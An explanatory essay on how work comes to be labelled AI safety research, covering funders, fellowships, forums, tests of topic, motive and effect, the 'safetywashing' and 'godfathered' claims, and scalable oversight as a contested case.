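# How research comes to be labelled AI safety research

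## What the safety label is and who applies it

AI safety research is the part of artificial intelligence research that deals with the harm AI systems might do, from a chatbot's dangerous medical advice to the loss of human control over machines more capable than people. A simple definition counts a project as safety research if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce such harm, although *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) argues that this doesn't fit how people in the field talk. The safety label is the public classification of a paper, project, team or whole research area as AI safety research. Companies, funders, training programmes, conferences and forum moderators each apply it on their own terms, and no examining body awards it. *Safetywashing* (2024), a paper from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, describes the field as "poorly defined and inconsistently measured".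 It also claims that some work is accepted as safety research because of its writers' standing, which it calls being "godfathered" in.

Whether a paper counts as AI safety research can depend on how it presents its results. In May 2023, OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, published *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*. Its researchers had trained a language model (a program that learns from huge amounts of text to produce more text) to solve mathematical problems, and rewarded it for each correct step of its working. They called this process supervision, while outcome supervision rewards only the final answer. The paper reports a record score and adds that the method has "an important alignment benefit", since it directly trains the model to reason in steps that people endorse. (Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system's goals and behaviour to fit human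 values.) This paper would normally count as safety research, but a product team's paper with the same method, model and scores would not if it reported only that process supervision gets more problems right.

There is a real argument behind the added sentence. When the reward depends only on final answers, models regularly reach correct ones by wrong reasoning, and people who supervise a model want to be able to trust its reasoning. OpenAI also argued that companies under competitive pressure may not adopt a safer method if it makes a model perform worse, a loss the field calls an alignment tax. In mathematics, process supervision improved performance, so the tax was negative. A commenter under the copy of *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* on LessWrong, a web forum where many safety researchers post, objected that the experiments were about improving capabilities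 and related to safety only by analogy. That seems right about the evidence, because OpenAI measured accuracy but argued for the safety benefit without measuring it.

### Why safety and capability are hard to separate

"General capabilities" refers to how well a model performs across ordinary tasks of knowledge, reasoning and problem solving. Researchers measure this with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, so anyone can use them to compare models. A benchmark might have a few thousand exam questions and use the percentage of right answers as the score. Safety benchmarks work the same way, with tasks such as refusing to help a criminal or avoiding a common falsehood.

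One improvement can affect both safety and capability scores. Suppose a clinic uses a model to check prescriptions for dangerous drug combinations. A more capable model misses fewer of them, so fewer patients are harmed, though its developers may not have considered safety at all. The same improvement in chemistry would also make the model more useful to a poisoner. Whether the upgrade makes the world safer depends on which harms one counts, who has access and how reliably the model refuses harmful requests. Safety work can also have commercial effects, since a model that does what its users mean is less likely to cause an accident and sells better. *Safetywashing* found that scores on many safety benchmarks correlate highly with general capabilities, which is roughly what one would expect if safety and capability are this closely linked.

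Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, tries to distinguish alignment research from mainstream AI research by the kind of evidence each needs. Mainstream AI research shows what a system can do and reports its average performance, while alignment research has to show what nobody can get the system to do and to bound the worst case. A 99.9% success rate would be excellent in most of AI, but for safety purposes the other 0.1% matters more. By that standard, a record score in mathematics is weak evidence that a system is either safe or unsafe.

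Plenty of research that carries the label also seems to miss the standard. In a pilot sample of ten alignment papers, Navaie found worst-case or adversarial results in four and independent verification of the central claim in none. The study is tiny and had a single coder (the 95% interval for the four in ten runs from about 17% to 69%), but it shows that a paper can pass as alignment research without this kind of evidence.

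### Who applies the label

The companies that build the largest models apply the label when they name their teams, so readers take a paper from an alignment team to be alignment research before they open it. These companies also decide which of their papers to publish. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, a former OpenAI employee remembers the company's publication review as an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff, whose comments were mostly about how a paper would look.

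Fellowships attach the label to people. The ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme (MATS) pairs early-career researchers with mentors, and a project that a fellow takes on there counts as a safety project from the start, whatever its results. Transformer reports that applications rose about twentyfold in three years and that MATS is nearly as hard to get into as Harvard.

Funders apply the safety label through the headings of their grant programmes. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, has put more than $205 million into groups "navigating transformative AI" since January 2024, by Transformer's count. The recipients include non-profits, universities and individual researchers, and outsiders can tell from a grant under that heading what sort of work to expect from them.

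At academic conferences, authors mostly apply the label themselves, by picking a subject area on the submission form or by sending the paper to a safety workshop. The workshops came first. According to *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021), the field then had no independent conference, but safety workshops and panels had become regular events at big machine-learning conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML.

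People who compile databases and surveys of papers have to draw the line explicitly. Navaie's sampling plan takes alignment papers from four areas:

- reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers;
- red-teaming and safety evaluation, where testers try to provoke bad behaviour;
- mechanistic interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model;
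- robustness, which concerns how models hold up under unusual or hostile inputs.

RLHF is the surprising item on Navaie's list, because it did much to turn raw language models into chatbots that companies could sell, and they would want it with or without a safety motive. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a forum post that sorts about 115 organisations into seven types and their work into 17 research directions, also puts RLHF under technical safety. The post has a separate family for the growth of capabilities.

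Screening is most visible on forums. To join the AI Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, a person must first win "significant trust" from existing members. The suggested way is to post a lot of good alignment writing on LessWrong. The moderators say that working on alignment for a living is not enough.

### What follows from the label

The safety label's most obvious effect is on funding. US federal agencies have shown limited interest in alignment research, so most organisations in the field turn to donors who worry about advanced AI, and those donors fund work they recognise as safety work. This money attracts academics too. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, two academic researchers, explained the rush into mechanistic interpretability in a 2024 paper that Transformer quotes: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza."

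The label also influences careers. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation from the effective altruism movement (which tries to find ways to do the most good with limited resources), runs a job board sorted by cause. Shazeda Ahmed, a UCLA researcher who studies the AI safety community, said in the Overthink podcast episode *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed* that the board presents jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the UK government as ways to help prevent an AI catastrophe. A job at a company that builds the most capable models can therefore count as safety work. Already being known also helps people get hired. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been vetting applicants for a new team, told Transformer that someone familiar is "just so much easier" to take on than a stranger from the internet.

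The label's effect on a researcher's reputation depends on the audience. Until quite recently, most academics regarded alignment as a fringe interest, and Saphra compared their wariness to the suspicion people feel towards someone recruiting for a religion. That has changed quickly, and many students are now entering the field.

Access to policymakers often comes through people moving between organisations. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, founded the non-profit Alignment Research Center, and then became head of safety at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body. Fellowships are a more organised route. Jacob Metcalf of the research institute Data & Society said in an interview for *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024) that non-profits tied to effective altruism spend $10 million a year on fellowships in Congress. Metcalf is a critic of the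 movement and gave no source for the figure, so it is best treated as rough. Transformer gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving, which if anything makes its complaints about a tight circle of funders more believable.

*Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (Gieryn, 1983) examines how scientists separate science from other activities in practice, rather than looking for the one property that distinguishes it. Gieryn defines boundary-work as attributing selected characteristics to science in order to build a social boundary around it. Gieryn expected to find it where a profession wants to expand into a rival's territory, keep authority and resources for itself, or protect its autonomy. The characteristics change with the purpose. John Tyndall, a Victorian lecturer who campaigned for public support of science, stressed useful, empirical fact when the rival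 was religion and pure theory when the rival was engineering. In 1982 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences separated basic from applied research when it wanted to keep government controls away from university publications, and blurred the distinction when it wanted public money. Gieryn saw no bad faith in this, because science really is both pure and applied. Gieryn also expected the same style of argument in disputes between specialties within science, and process supervision fits well. It is a capabilities method and, plausibly, a safety method, so whoever presents it can truthfully describe it as either.

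### The study of the community's epistemic culture

In *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, published in *First Monday* in 2024, Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton (Klaudia Jaźwińska, Amy Winecoff, Archana Ahlawat and Mona Wang) studied the community that does much of this labelling. An epistemic culture is the set of methods, tools and habits of reasoning that a field uses to establish knowledge. The idea comes from Karin Knorr Cetina, who compared high-energy physics with molecular biology and found that the two fields did this quite differently.

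Ahmed and co-authors asked how social, intellectual and organisational practices build and sustain the AI safety community. They did a qualitative analysis of web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. The project began in 2022, when Ahmed became curious about the grants of the FTX Future Fund, the philanthropic arm of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange. In interviews, Ahmed also describes asking alignment researchers what they do all day, but that seems to belong to a companion project on work practices, which is listed separately in the notice for a talk at CITP, Princeton's centre for technology policy.

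Their main claim is that several overlapping groups have merged into one community, whose recruiting and research reinforce each other. The groups share an interest in effective altruism, existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential) and longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions. The paper opens with an imagined student who joins a campus reading group, discovers the forums, takes a job building language models and spends free evenings on safety papers posted by forum members. Those papers are often not peer reviewed. Ahmed told Overthink that people build on each other's work very quickly because of the sense of urgency.

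The Future Fund's prize illustrates how a competition can shape research. The fund published a 15% probability that, if artificial general intelligence arrived by 2070, humanity would go extinct or lose most of its potential through loss of control. It offered $500,000 for an analysis that moved this figure down to 7% or up to 35%, and entrants could submit by posting on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum or the Effective Altruism Forum under the prize's tag. Awards across the contest ranged from $15,000 to $1.5 million. After FTX went bankrupt, Beckstead added a note to *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* saying that the money would very probably never arrive. Open Philanthropy (2023) ran a smaller successor, with $225,000 for six winning entries. A prize that pays for movement in either direction doesn't reward agreement with the funder, but it does draw attention to the funder's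 question, in the funder's terms and on the community's forums.

Transformer's reporting on METR gives the clearest example of these close networks. METR, a non-profit that tests the most advanced models, began as a project of the Alignment Research Center. Its founder and several of its researchers came from the companies whose models it tests, and it has hired people from Coefficient Giving and 80,000 Hours. Money can also connect people to the community who don't think of themselves as members. Some computer science professors used Future Fund grants to buy themselves out of a semester's teaching. Ahmed said in the conversation with Hendrix that they thought of the money as a grant like any other. Ahmed also said that the community does not routinely disclose such ties, and described seeing forum posts that advised playing down a link to effective altruism.

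Ahmed and colleagues are critics, and the contributors to the special issue of *First Monday* in which they published were also critics who reviewed one another's papers, so they formed a fairly close network too. Their description may still be right, and much of it matches what Transformer heard from people inside the field. But most research fields have prizes, favourite venues and married colleagues, and a study of one community can't show that it is unusual. Ahmed and colleagues chose not to examine in depth the neighbouring AI ethics community, which concentrates on present-day harms such as bias. A study of this design also can't show how many papers received the safety label because of who wrote them. To find that out, someone would have to show readers the same paper under different names, or with and without a sentence about its alignment benefit, and see how they classified it.

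## Topic, motive and effect as tests of what counts

To decide whether a paper is safety research, one can look at its subject, at what its authors were trying to do, or at what changed because of it. Stated exactly, the tests are:

- Topic: a paper is safety research if and only if it is about harm from AI systems or ways to prevent that harm.
- Motive: a paper is safety research if and only if its authors did the work in order to prevent or reduce such harm.
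- Effect: a paper is safety research if and only if AI systems do less harm than they would have done without it.

The tests of topic, motive and effect can easily give different results for the same paper. If a team tries to stop chatbots from encouraging self-harm and publishes a training method that turns out not to work, its paper passes on topic and motive but fails on effect. If a product team rewrites a chatbot's memory to save money, and the new version happens to stop leaking users' medical details, a paper about the change passes only on effect. All three tests also depend on which harms one counts, and much of the disagreement about the safety label is about that choice.

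### Topic

A paper's topic is the easiest thing to check, because the evidence is all in the paper. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) came close to testing for topic alone in *AI Safety for Everyone*, their review of mostly peer-reviewed literature. They searched two academic databases for papers that combined a term for AI with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and added more by following citations from 11 influential papers. They kept 383 of the 2,783 papers they found, dropping those that weren't mainly about AI, that were too closely tied to one application, or whose stated motivation did not include a clear need for safe AI.

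The largest share of the 383 papers deals with noise and outliers, such as wrongly labelled training data. Another group deals with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, often imperceptibly, to make a model go wrong. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is a natural extension of ordinary engineering safety. They may be right, but searching for "robust" was bound to bring in plenty of work that engineers and statisticians would have done anyway.

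The list of topics also changes over time. In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) start from the definition used in safety science, the engineering discipline behind industrial safety standards, which counts a system as safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. They argue that people now also use the word for new kinds of harm, such as systemic injustice and human extinction, and for milder ones, such as a chatbot's effect on its user's mood. By the original definition, a car that hits pedestrians is a standard safety problem, while algorithmic bias and rogue superintelligence are both later additions. This conflicts with the view that one of those two is the field's original subject and the other does not belong.

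### Motive

*TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* (Riedel and Deibel, 2020) sets out an unusually full motive test. The database lists research on the safety of transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Riedel and Deibel built it to help donors assess safety organisations and to give later literature reviews a starting point. Alex, Lifland and colleagues (2021) turned the database into a test for language models in *RAFT*, which reproduces the labelling rule in full.

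The main condition is that a paper's contents must be "directly motivated by, and substantively inform" the challenge of making transformative AI turn out well. The paper must also have real content on safety, not only capabilities, and be written for researchers rather than the public. It must meet a low standard of seriousness, but it doesn't need to be peer reviewed.

A paper doesn't need to mention transformative AI to count as safety research, because Riedel and Deibel wanted to find researchers whose institutions would think the subject too weird. But there were far too many papers relevant to safety to include them all, so they excluded any paper that its authors would probably have written even if nobody had worried about transformative AI. This rule excludes most work on adversarial examples, which people have commercial and near-term reasons to do, and most work on self-driving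 cars. It generally includes work on the decision theory of very capable AI. Riedel and Deibel admit that judging motivation is "inherently subjective".

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, pointed out in the comments that the exclusion can rule out a line of research because it succeeded. Once a whole field is working on a problem, it looks as though the work would have happened anyway. Steinhardt's example was verification, which tries to prove mathematically that small changes to an input can't change a neural network's answer. Two early papers, one of which Steinhardt had worked on, made enough progress to draw in many other academics. If a few people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, had worked on verification and got little attention, Steinhardt thought their papers would reliably have met the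 criteria. Riedel replied that the MIRI papers shouldn't qualify either, which is consistent but still excludes the successful work.

Riedel also explained that "motivation" meant a topic was unusually likely to lead to later results on the safety of transformative AI, and had nothing to do with the authors' altruism. Motivation in this sense is closer to a forecast of effect than to a judgement about the authors' intentions, though few people would guess this from the wording of the rule.

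### How well people and models applied the rule

Alex and colleagues gave each labeller the rule and 50 correctly labelled examples, then scored the labeller on other items from the database using F1. For each label, precision (P) is the share of items given the label that deserve it, and recall (R) is the share of items deserving the label that get it. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), averaged over the two labels, and a perfect labeller scores 1.

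Crowd workers scored 0.609, and OpenAI's language models GPT-3 and GPT-2 scored 0.656 and 0.612. Always guessing the same label scored 0.344, so the two labels must have been about equally common, and tossing a coin would have scored about 0.5. The crowd workers were only somewhat better than chance, although five of them voted on each item and they could search the internet. They labelled only 100 items, so GPT-3's lead over them could easily be luck.

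Language models have improved greatly since 2021, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest. The workers' scores still suggest that the rule was hard for outsiders to apply. Alex and colleagues attributed this result to the workers' lack of expertise in AI safety, but the answer key may also have been unreliable. It consisted of Riedel and Deibel's own judgements, and Riedel, who called the database a personal side project and claimed no technical expertise, was sure that they had made mistakes. A worker who reasonably disagreed with them about a borderline paper still lost marks.

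### Gemini and the MATS papers

In 2026 a forum post, *Does research from matsprogram.org/research aim to help reduce P(doom)?*, used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to judge the motive behind ten papers from the MATS fellowship. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI leads to catastrophe.) The poster gave Gemini each paper in a fresh conversation and asked whether the work aims to help reduce existential risks from highly capable AI, and whether it aims to still be relevant for strong superintelligence. Gemini answered yes to the first question for all ten papers and to the second for nine.

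Gemini mostly repeated the authors' own reasons. For each of the ten papers, it used the word "explicitly" about something the paper or its authors state. It counted a paper on detecting lies because the authors wrote that the largest risks come from future, more capable models. Its only no was for a test of situational awareness (what a model knows about itself and its circumstances), and it cited the limitations section, where the authors expected models to outgrow the test before long. Gemini occasionally argued from the topic instead. It counted a paper on models that manipulate their users partly because it considered the problem a core challenge in AI safety.

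A reader who has only the paper can't judge its aim much better than this. But MATS fellows write for readers who expect a paragraph about future risks, so finding one is weak evidence of why they did the work. Gemini answered yes for all ten papers, but they all came from a safety fellowship and there was no comparison group, so the result doesn't show whether Gemini can distinguish work motivated by safety from work that only mentions safety in its introduction. The poster could have tested this by including ten papers from a company's product team, or the same ten papers with their introductions removed.

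### Counting every kind of harm

Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend what they call the Safety Conception, the simple definition of AI safety as work that aims to reduce harm. This is also a motive test, but it counts every kind of harm from AI, so it includes work on bias, misinformation and privacy as well as work on human extinction. It still excludes most research on who may legitimately hold power over AI, on justice for people whom AI has already harmed, and on new forms of political representation, because most of that research has a goal other than preventing harm.

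Harding and Kirk-Giannini borrow a distinction from the philosopher Sally Haslanger to explain why such a natural definition needs defending. A group's manifest concept is the one its members think they are applying, and its operative concept is the one that determines how they classify things. Someone might sincerely say that all harm from AI counts and still leave a paper on biased hiring software off a safety reading list. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think this kind of mismatch is common. Their evidence is mainly quotations, such as a Wikipedia article that defines AI safety as preventing any harmful consequences and then says the field is particularly concerned with existential risks. These quotations show that prominent people and organisations emphasise catastrophe, but they are weaker evidence about how people sort actual papers.

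Harding and Kirk-Giannini then ask which concept of AI safety it would be best to have. They judge each candidate by whether it explains why the field's standard research belongs together and whether using it would help to reduce harm. They compare the Safety Conception with two narrower conceptions. One restricts AI safety to catastrophic harms from future systems, and the other to work that uses the methods of safety engineering.

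On the first purpose, they point out that researchers do most technical safety work on existing models, and that subjects such as interpretability have no special connection with catastrophe. The text a language model learned from can cause it to produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions. The engineering definition leaves out theoretical work on whether intelligent agents would have reasons to seek power, even though this work has been central to the field.

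Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine a research community organised around each definition. Under the broad one, people rank projects by how much harm they expect them to prevent. Under the others, whole classes of useful work automatically lose priority, and policymakers don't hear from the experts in it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini add that two papers could report similar experiments while only one presented them as relevant to future systems. In practice, they say, that paper would come from people who already define safety in terms of catastrophe, so the narrow definition works as gatekeeping. To the worry that work on catastrophic risk would suffer under the broad definition, they reply that it would lose its automatic priority but would still come first if it prevented the most harm.

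A definition determines which projects belong to a field but not how anyone ranks them, which is a problem for this argument. Harding and Kirk-Giannini give their broad community an ideal ranking as well as a broad definition, and their conclusion depends mostly on the ranking. A real community with the same definition might rank projects by fashion or by which harms were in the news. A community with a narrow definition needn't cause neglect either, if other people have the money and standing to work on other harms.

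A very broad label is also less informative. Fearnley and Habli quote the philosopher John Tasioulas, who complained that the declaration from the 2023 AI summit stretched safety to "Pretty much all values under the sun". Breadth was a practical problem for Riedel too, because a database of everything relevant to safety would have been unmanageable.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini are right that sorting identical experiments by their papers' introductions is arbitrary. But a broad field can contain narrower lists, provided their names make the narrower scope clear, as "TAI safety" does. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would resist a separate discipline for existential risk under any name, because they want researchers on different harms to learn from one another, but a reading list for donors doesn't prevent that.

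### Effect

A paper passes the effect test if the expected harm from AI is lower with the paper published than without it. Nobody can observe both cases, so applying the test means guessing what would have happened otherwise. Steinhardt accepted that other people would probably have produced papers similar to the disputed robustness papers within about three years. On that view, the benefit of the disputed papers is a head start of up to three years. Riedel and Deibel's rule depends instead on whether the authors would have done the work without a particular worry.

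Under a stricter version, a paper passes if it improves some safety property more than it improves general capabilities, a result known as differential safety progress. The two improvements must be measured on a common scale, such as the typical spread between models' scores on each. A training method that raises a model's honesty by half of that spread and its general capabilities by the whole of it fails the stricter version, though it might still reduce harm overall and so pass the simple one. For benchmarks, one proposed measure is the capabilities correlation, which is how closely models' safety scores follow their general capabilities.

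People can also disagree about whether a whole line of work helps or hurts safety. Inchul Yum argued in 2024 that progress on alignment is likely to make the world less safe on balance, because malicious people would find well-aligned systems easier to control. Kirk-Giannini responds sceptically in *Is Alignment Unsafe?*. If Yum were right, though, much of the field's central work would pass the tests of topic and motive but fail the test of effect.

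The effect test is also hard to apply because funders and conference organisers have to classify work long before anyone knows what it changed. They can only forecast its effect, usually from the paper's topic, its results and what its authors say it is for, which brings back some of the evidence that the test was supposed to replace.

### Four hard cases

Motive needs two columns here, because Riedel and Deibel's rule and the Safety Conception give such different answers.

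| Research | Topic | Motive: transformative AI | Motive: any harm from AI | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples | Yes | Usually no | Yes, if the authors want to prevent failures or attacks | Defences help, but a new attack may help attackers first |
| Safety of self-driving cars | Yes | Usually no | Yes | Fewer crashes, if it works |
| A dataset for measuring bias | Depends on whether the list of harms includes bias | Usually no | Yes, if the aim is to reduce discrimination | Little until developers act on the measurements |
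| A method that makes answers more accurate | No | Usually no | Only if the authors aim to prevent harmful mistakes | Fewer mistakes, but also more general capability |

Process supervision, OpenAI's method of rewarding each correct step in a solution, belongs in the last row. A company would want more accurate mathematics whether or not it worried about transformative AI, so the method probably fails Riedel and Deibel's rule, even with a sentence about alignment in the paper. That sentence could matter a great deal under the Safety Conception, because it may be the only evidence of the authors' aim. Excluding papers that people would have written anyway is harsh on good mainstream work, but it makes the label harder to get by adding a sentence about alignment.

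Careful reviewers can disagree widely about whether robustness research counts as AI safety research. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh cite a benchmark of robustness to corruptions and perturbations as a representative and influential paper on noise and outliers. Riedel did not doubt the quality of what is evidently the same paper, by Dan Hendrycks and a co-author, but called it very borderline and would have left it out on a second look.

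### Why motive brings in the authors

Of the three tests, only motive gives a reader a direct reason to look at who wrote a paper, because motives are facts about people and a paper can omit or misstate them. A reader can find the topic in the paper itself, and the effect depends on what a method does and how people use it. A well-known author may increase the effect by attracting more readers, but that doesn't make a harmful effect beneficial.

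Riedel and Deibel deliberately increased this difficulty by including papers that don't mention transformative AI. They then had to look for the motive elsewhere, and the obvious places are an author's employer, earlier papers and funders. This is reasonable, because someone who has worked on alignment for ten years is more likely than a randomly chosen engineer to have written their next paper to advance alignment. But the same inference can lead to including one paper and excluding another that is nearly identical.

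Steinhardt gave a possible example in a comment under *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*. The database included AugMix, a paper by Hendrycks and others, but not the robustness benchmark, which had the same first author, came out the same year and had four times as many citations. Steinhardt wrote that the main difference was that AugMix had co-authors from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The omission seems to result mostly from how Riedel and Deibel searched. They asked safety organisations for their publications and went through review articles, so they could easily miss a paper from outside those organisations before anyone considered why it was written.

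Steinhardt also suspected a bias in the judging, since people assessing motivation may rely on an organisation's "branding". Riedel agreed that this could happen. Some DeepMind papers covered almost the same topics as outsiders' papers, and Riedel proposed dropping most of them from both groups. Riedel also noticed that explicit discussion of transformative AI makes a paper's connection with safety easier to see, but might lead a non-expert to overestimate that connection. A motive test can therefore favour authors at organisations known for safety work and authors who explicitly mention transformative AI.

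It is hard to tell how much authors' names add to what the text already reveals. Alex and colleagues left the author field out of GPT-3's prompt because they thought it unlikely to help much, and GPT-3 still did better than guessing. They didn't report results with the names included. GPT-3 may also have seen where each item appeared, and "AI Alignment Forum" is a strong hint that an item is safety research.

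*AI Safety World*, a map of the field, includes reputation in its written criteria for listing organisations. An organisation must aim to reduce existential risk from AI and have produced at least one piece of work towards that goal, but the editors may make an exception for a new one if its founders have a good track record. This exception is sensible for a training programme that hasn't yet had time to produce anything, but it is less necessary for a finished paper because readers can examine the work itself.

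## Safety by association and the argument about authorship

Someone who judges a paper by its authors' motives has a reason to look at their names. In *Safetywashing*, Richard Ren and 11 co-authors describe a cruder habit, which they call safety by association. Readers assume a paper is safety research because it comes from a safety team or a famous safety researcher, whatever it contains.

In a three-sentence passage near the end of the December 2024 preprint, Ren and colleagues write that people often label such research "safety-relevant by default". They add that it is often "godfathered" in even when it is "one reframing and a new author list away" from looking like a standard capabilities paper. They conclude that the decision about whether an area is relevant to safety is often "sociological rather than scientific".

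The preprint doesn't define "godfathered". The usual expression is "grandfathered in", for someone who keeps an old privilege when the rules change, so the word may be a pun or a slip. Taken literally, it suggests a patron who vouches for a newcomer, which fits the rest of the passage. The preprint gives no data for the claim and names no paper that got the label this way. Its many measurements are all of how models score on benchmarks, which can't show why anyone called a paper safety research.

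The main text of *Safetywashing* in the NeurIPS 2024 proceedings doesn't contain the passage, which appears in the preprint. In the preprint's abstract, *Safetywashing* warns that developers can misrepresent capability improvements as safety advances, and it proposes a definition of AI safety. In the proceedings abstract, it does neither and mainly advises researchers to prefer safety metrics that don't simply improve with scale. A page limit might explain the omission, but the preprint is the source for the claim about godfathering.

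Dan Hendrycks, who contributed the idea for *Safetywashing*, co-founded the Center for AI Safety and is a famous safety researcher by most standards. If the paper's claim is right, it would therefore get the safety label by default. Riedel and Deibel's database had also left out Hendrycks's robustness benchmark, which gave him relevant experience of the problem but might make it look more common to him than it is.

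### The argument in four steps

Written out in full, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. People treat work by safety teams and famous safety researchers as safety research by default.
2. Some of this work has the same content as ordinary capabilities research.
3. If other people had done the same work, it would not get the safety label.
4. So the judgement that it is safety research is social and not scientific.

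"One reframing and a new author list" changes two things at once. A paper might lose the safety label because its authors changed, or because someone cut the paragraph about future risks from the introduction. In the second case, the label depends on the text, not on the authors' fame. The framing alone could plausibly decide whether OpenAI's process supervision paper is labelled safety research.

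Ren and colleagues also slip from discussing individual pieces of research to discussing whether "an area" is relevant to safety. A reader might well give a famous author the benefit of the doubt over one paper, but an area contains hundreds of papers by many people, and its standing depends on much more than its authors' names. Evidence about how names affect single papers would therefore only partly support their conclusion about areas.

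### How far the default goes

People do often start from the source when they label research, as with MATS projects and papers from companies' alignment teams. But this default is only a problem if nobody revises it, and people sometimes do. The commenter who objected that process supervision was capabilities work knew that it came from OpenAI and that the paper discussed alignment. Nobody seems to have counted how often such objections change anything, so "often" in the passage is a plausible guess.

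*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) sorts papers by keywords rather than by who wrote them. Roytburg and Miller wrote lists of 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, kept papers that matched at least one, and had a language model check that each paper belonged. They then scored each paper by the share of its matched keywords that were safety keywords. Of 6,442 papers, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 matched only ethics keywords and 609 matched both. They based each author's score on the author's papers, which is the reverse of safety by association.

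Sorting by content doesn't produce agreement, though. *Whose Safety?* (2026) compares its own classification with a version of Roytburg and Miller's in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash decides whether a paper's main contribution is to safety or ethics. The comparison covers 4,317 papers that appear in both datasets. Roytburg and Miller's method put 1,882 of them under safety, and *Whose Safety?* classifies those 1,882 as follows:

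| Class in *Whose Safety?* | Share of the 1,882 papers |
|---|---|
| General machine learning | 32.1% |
| Reliability | 31.0% |
| Safety | 27.3% |
| Ethics | 9.6% |

Much of the disagreement is about definitions. Roytburg and Miller count robustness, uncertainty and verification as safety, while *Whose Safety?* puts them under reliability. Counting the reliability papers as safety raises the agreement to 58.3%. Many of the remaining disputed papers use safety vocabulary in another sense, as in "conservative" reinforcement learning, where the word describes a cautious way of estimating rewards. So two careful classifiers can disagree about most of the papers in a set without either being influenced by who wrote them. Anyone who suspects godfathering in a particular case first has to rule out a difference in definitions.

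### Scalable oversight as an example

*Whose Safety?* also gives some support to the claim that safety work and ordinary research can have the same content, since it classifies nearly a third of the other study's safety papers as general machine learning. But those papers come from across the field, while the claim in *Safetywashing* is about safety teams. The closest thing to an example there is scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI systems on tasks that people can't judge unaided. A company might want to train a model to write software too complicated for its engineers to check, and would need a reliable way to tell good code from code with a subtle malicious flaw.

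Ren and colleagues give intuitive arguments for and against scalable oversight, mainly to show how little such arguments settle. The argument for it is that people will need to supervise superhuman systems somehow, and human ratings won't be good enough once the raters can't follow what they are rating. The argument against it is that a company that wants to keep improving its models will need better-than-human feedback anyway, for the same reason. On this view, scalable oversight is "late-stage capabilities" research, because it removes an obstacle that developers only meet once their models are very good. Another argument against it is that other safety measures, such as lie detectors and monitors for malicious code, might serve much of the same purpose.

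Ren and colleagues' own objection is about the evidence. Researchers often test scalable oversight on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that are hard to answer even with a search engine, and QuALITY, which tests understanding of long passages. Scores on both correlate closely with models' general capabilities. Ren and colleagues conclude that many of the methods developed on such datasets are repackaged ways of making models answer questions better. They also observe that people increasingly use "scalable oversight" to refer to process-based feedback and improvements in mathematics, which fairly describes OpenAI's process supervision. The version of *Safetywashing* in the NeurIPS proceedings goes further and includes GPQA among the 14 benchmarks it uses to measure general capabilities.

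This shows that the datasets overlap, but not that the research does. GPQA was meant to help people find ways for human experts to get truthful information from systems that know more than they do. Suppose a biologist has to judge a model's answer to a hard physics question, and two copies of the model argue for different answers. The interesting result is how much more often the biologist picks the right answer with the debate than without it. A better model may score higher on GPQA and still leave the biologist just as easy to fool. A paper that measures the biologist's accuracy therefore has a different subject from ordinary capabilities research, even though it uses the same questions. The complaint seems fair when a paper reports only that the model got more questions right. The argument requires only that some papers are like this, and process supervision is already one plausible case.

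Ren and colleagues write, "for sociological context", that scalable oversight had attracted a lot of interest from researchers at Google DeepMind and Anthropic who belonged to the effective altruism movement, but limited interest from the wider AI research community. They give no figures or source, and the remark describes the field in 2024.

Even if the remark is accurate, its implications are unclear. A close community may have adopted a topic and vouched for its own members' work. There are also innocent explanations: people who worry about superhuman AI may be the ones who work on supervising it, or the companies with the most capable models may have met the problem first. The remark is also slightly at odds with the charge that scalable oversight is generic capabilities research, because the wider community likes capabilities research and would have had good reason to join in. Perhaps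 outsiders didn't need it yet. Under Riedel and Deibel's rule, which excludes work that people would have done without worrying about transformative AI, a lack of outside interest supports the safety label.

### Evidence that names change judgements

There seems to be no direct evidence on whether the same work would lose the safety label if it carried other authors' names. But sociologists and computer scientists have studied how authors' names affect other scientific judgements for decades.

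In *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), the sociologist Robert K. Merton argued that eminent scientists get too much credit for their contributions and unknown ones too little. The name comes from a verse in the Gospel of Matthew in which those who have are given more. Merton drew mainly on Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with American Nobel laureates. He found the pattern both when scientists of very unequal reputation write a paper together and when they make the same discovery independently. One physics laureate admitted to probably getting credit for things other people had worked out.

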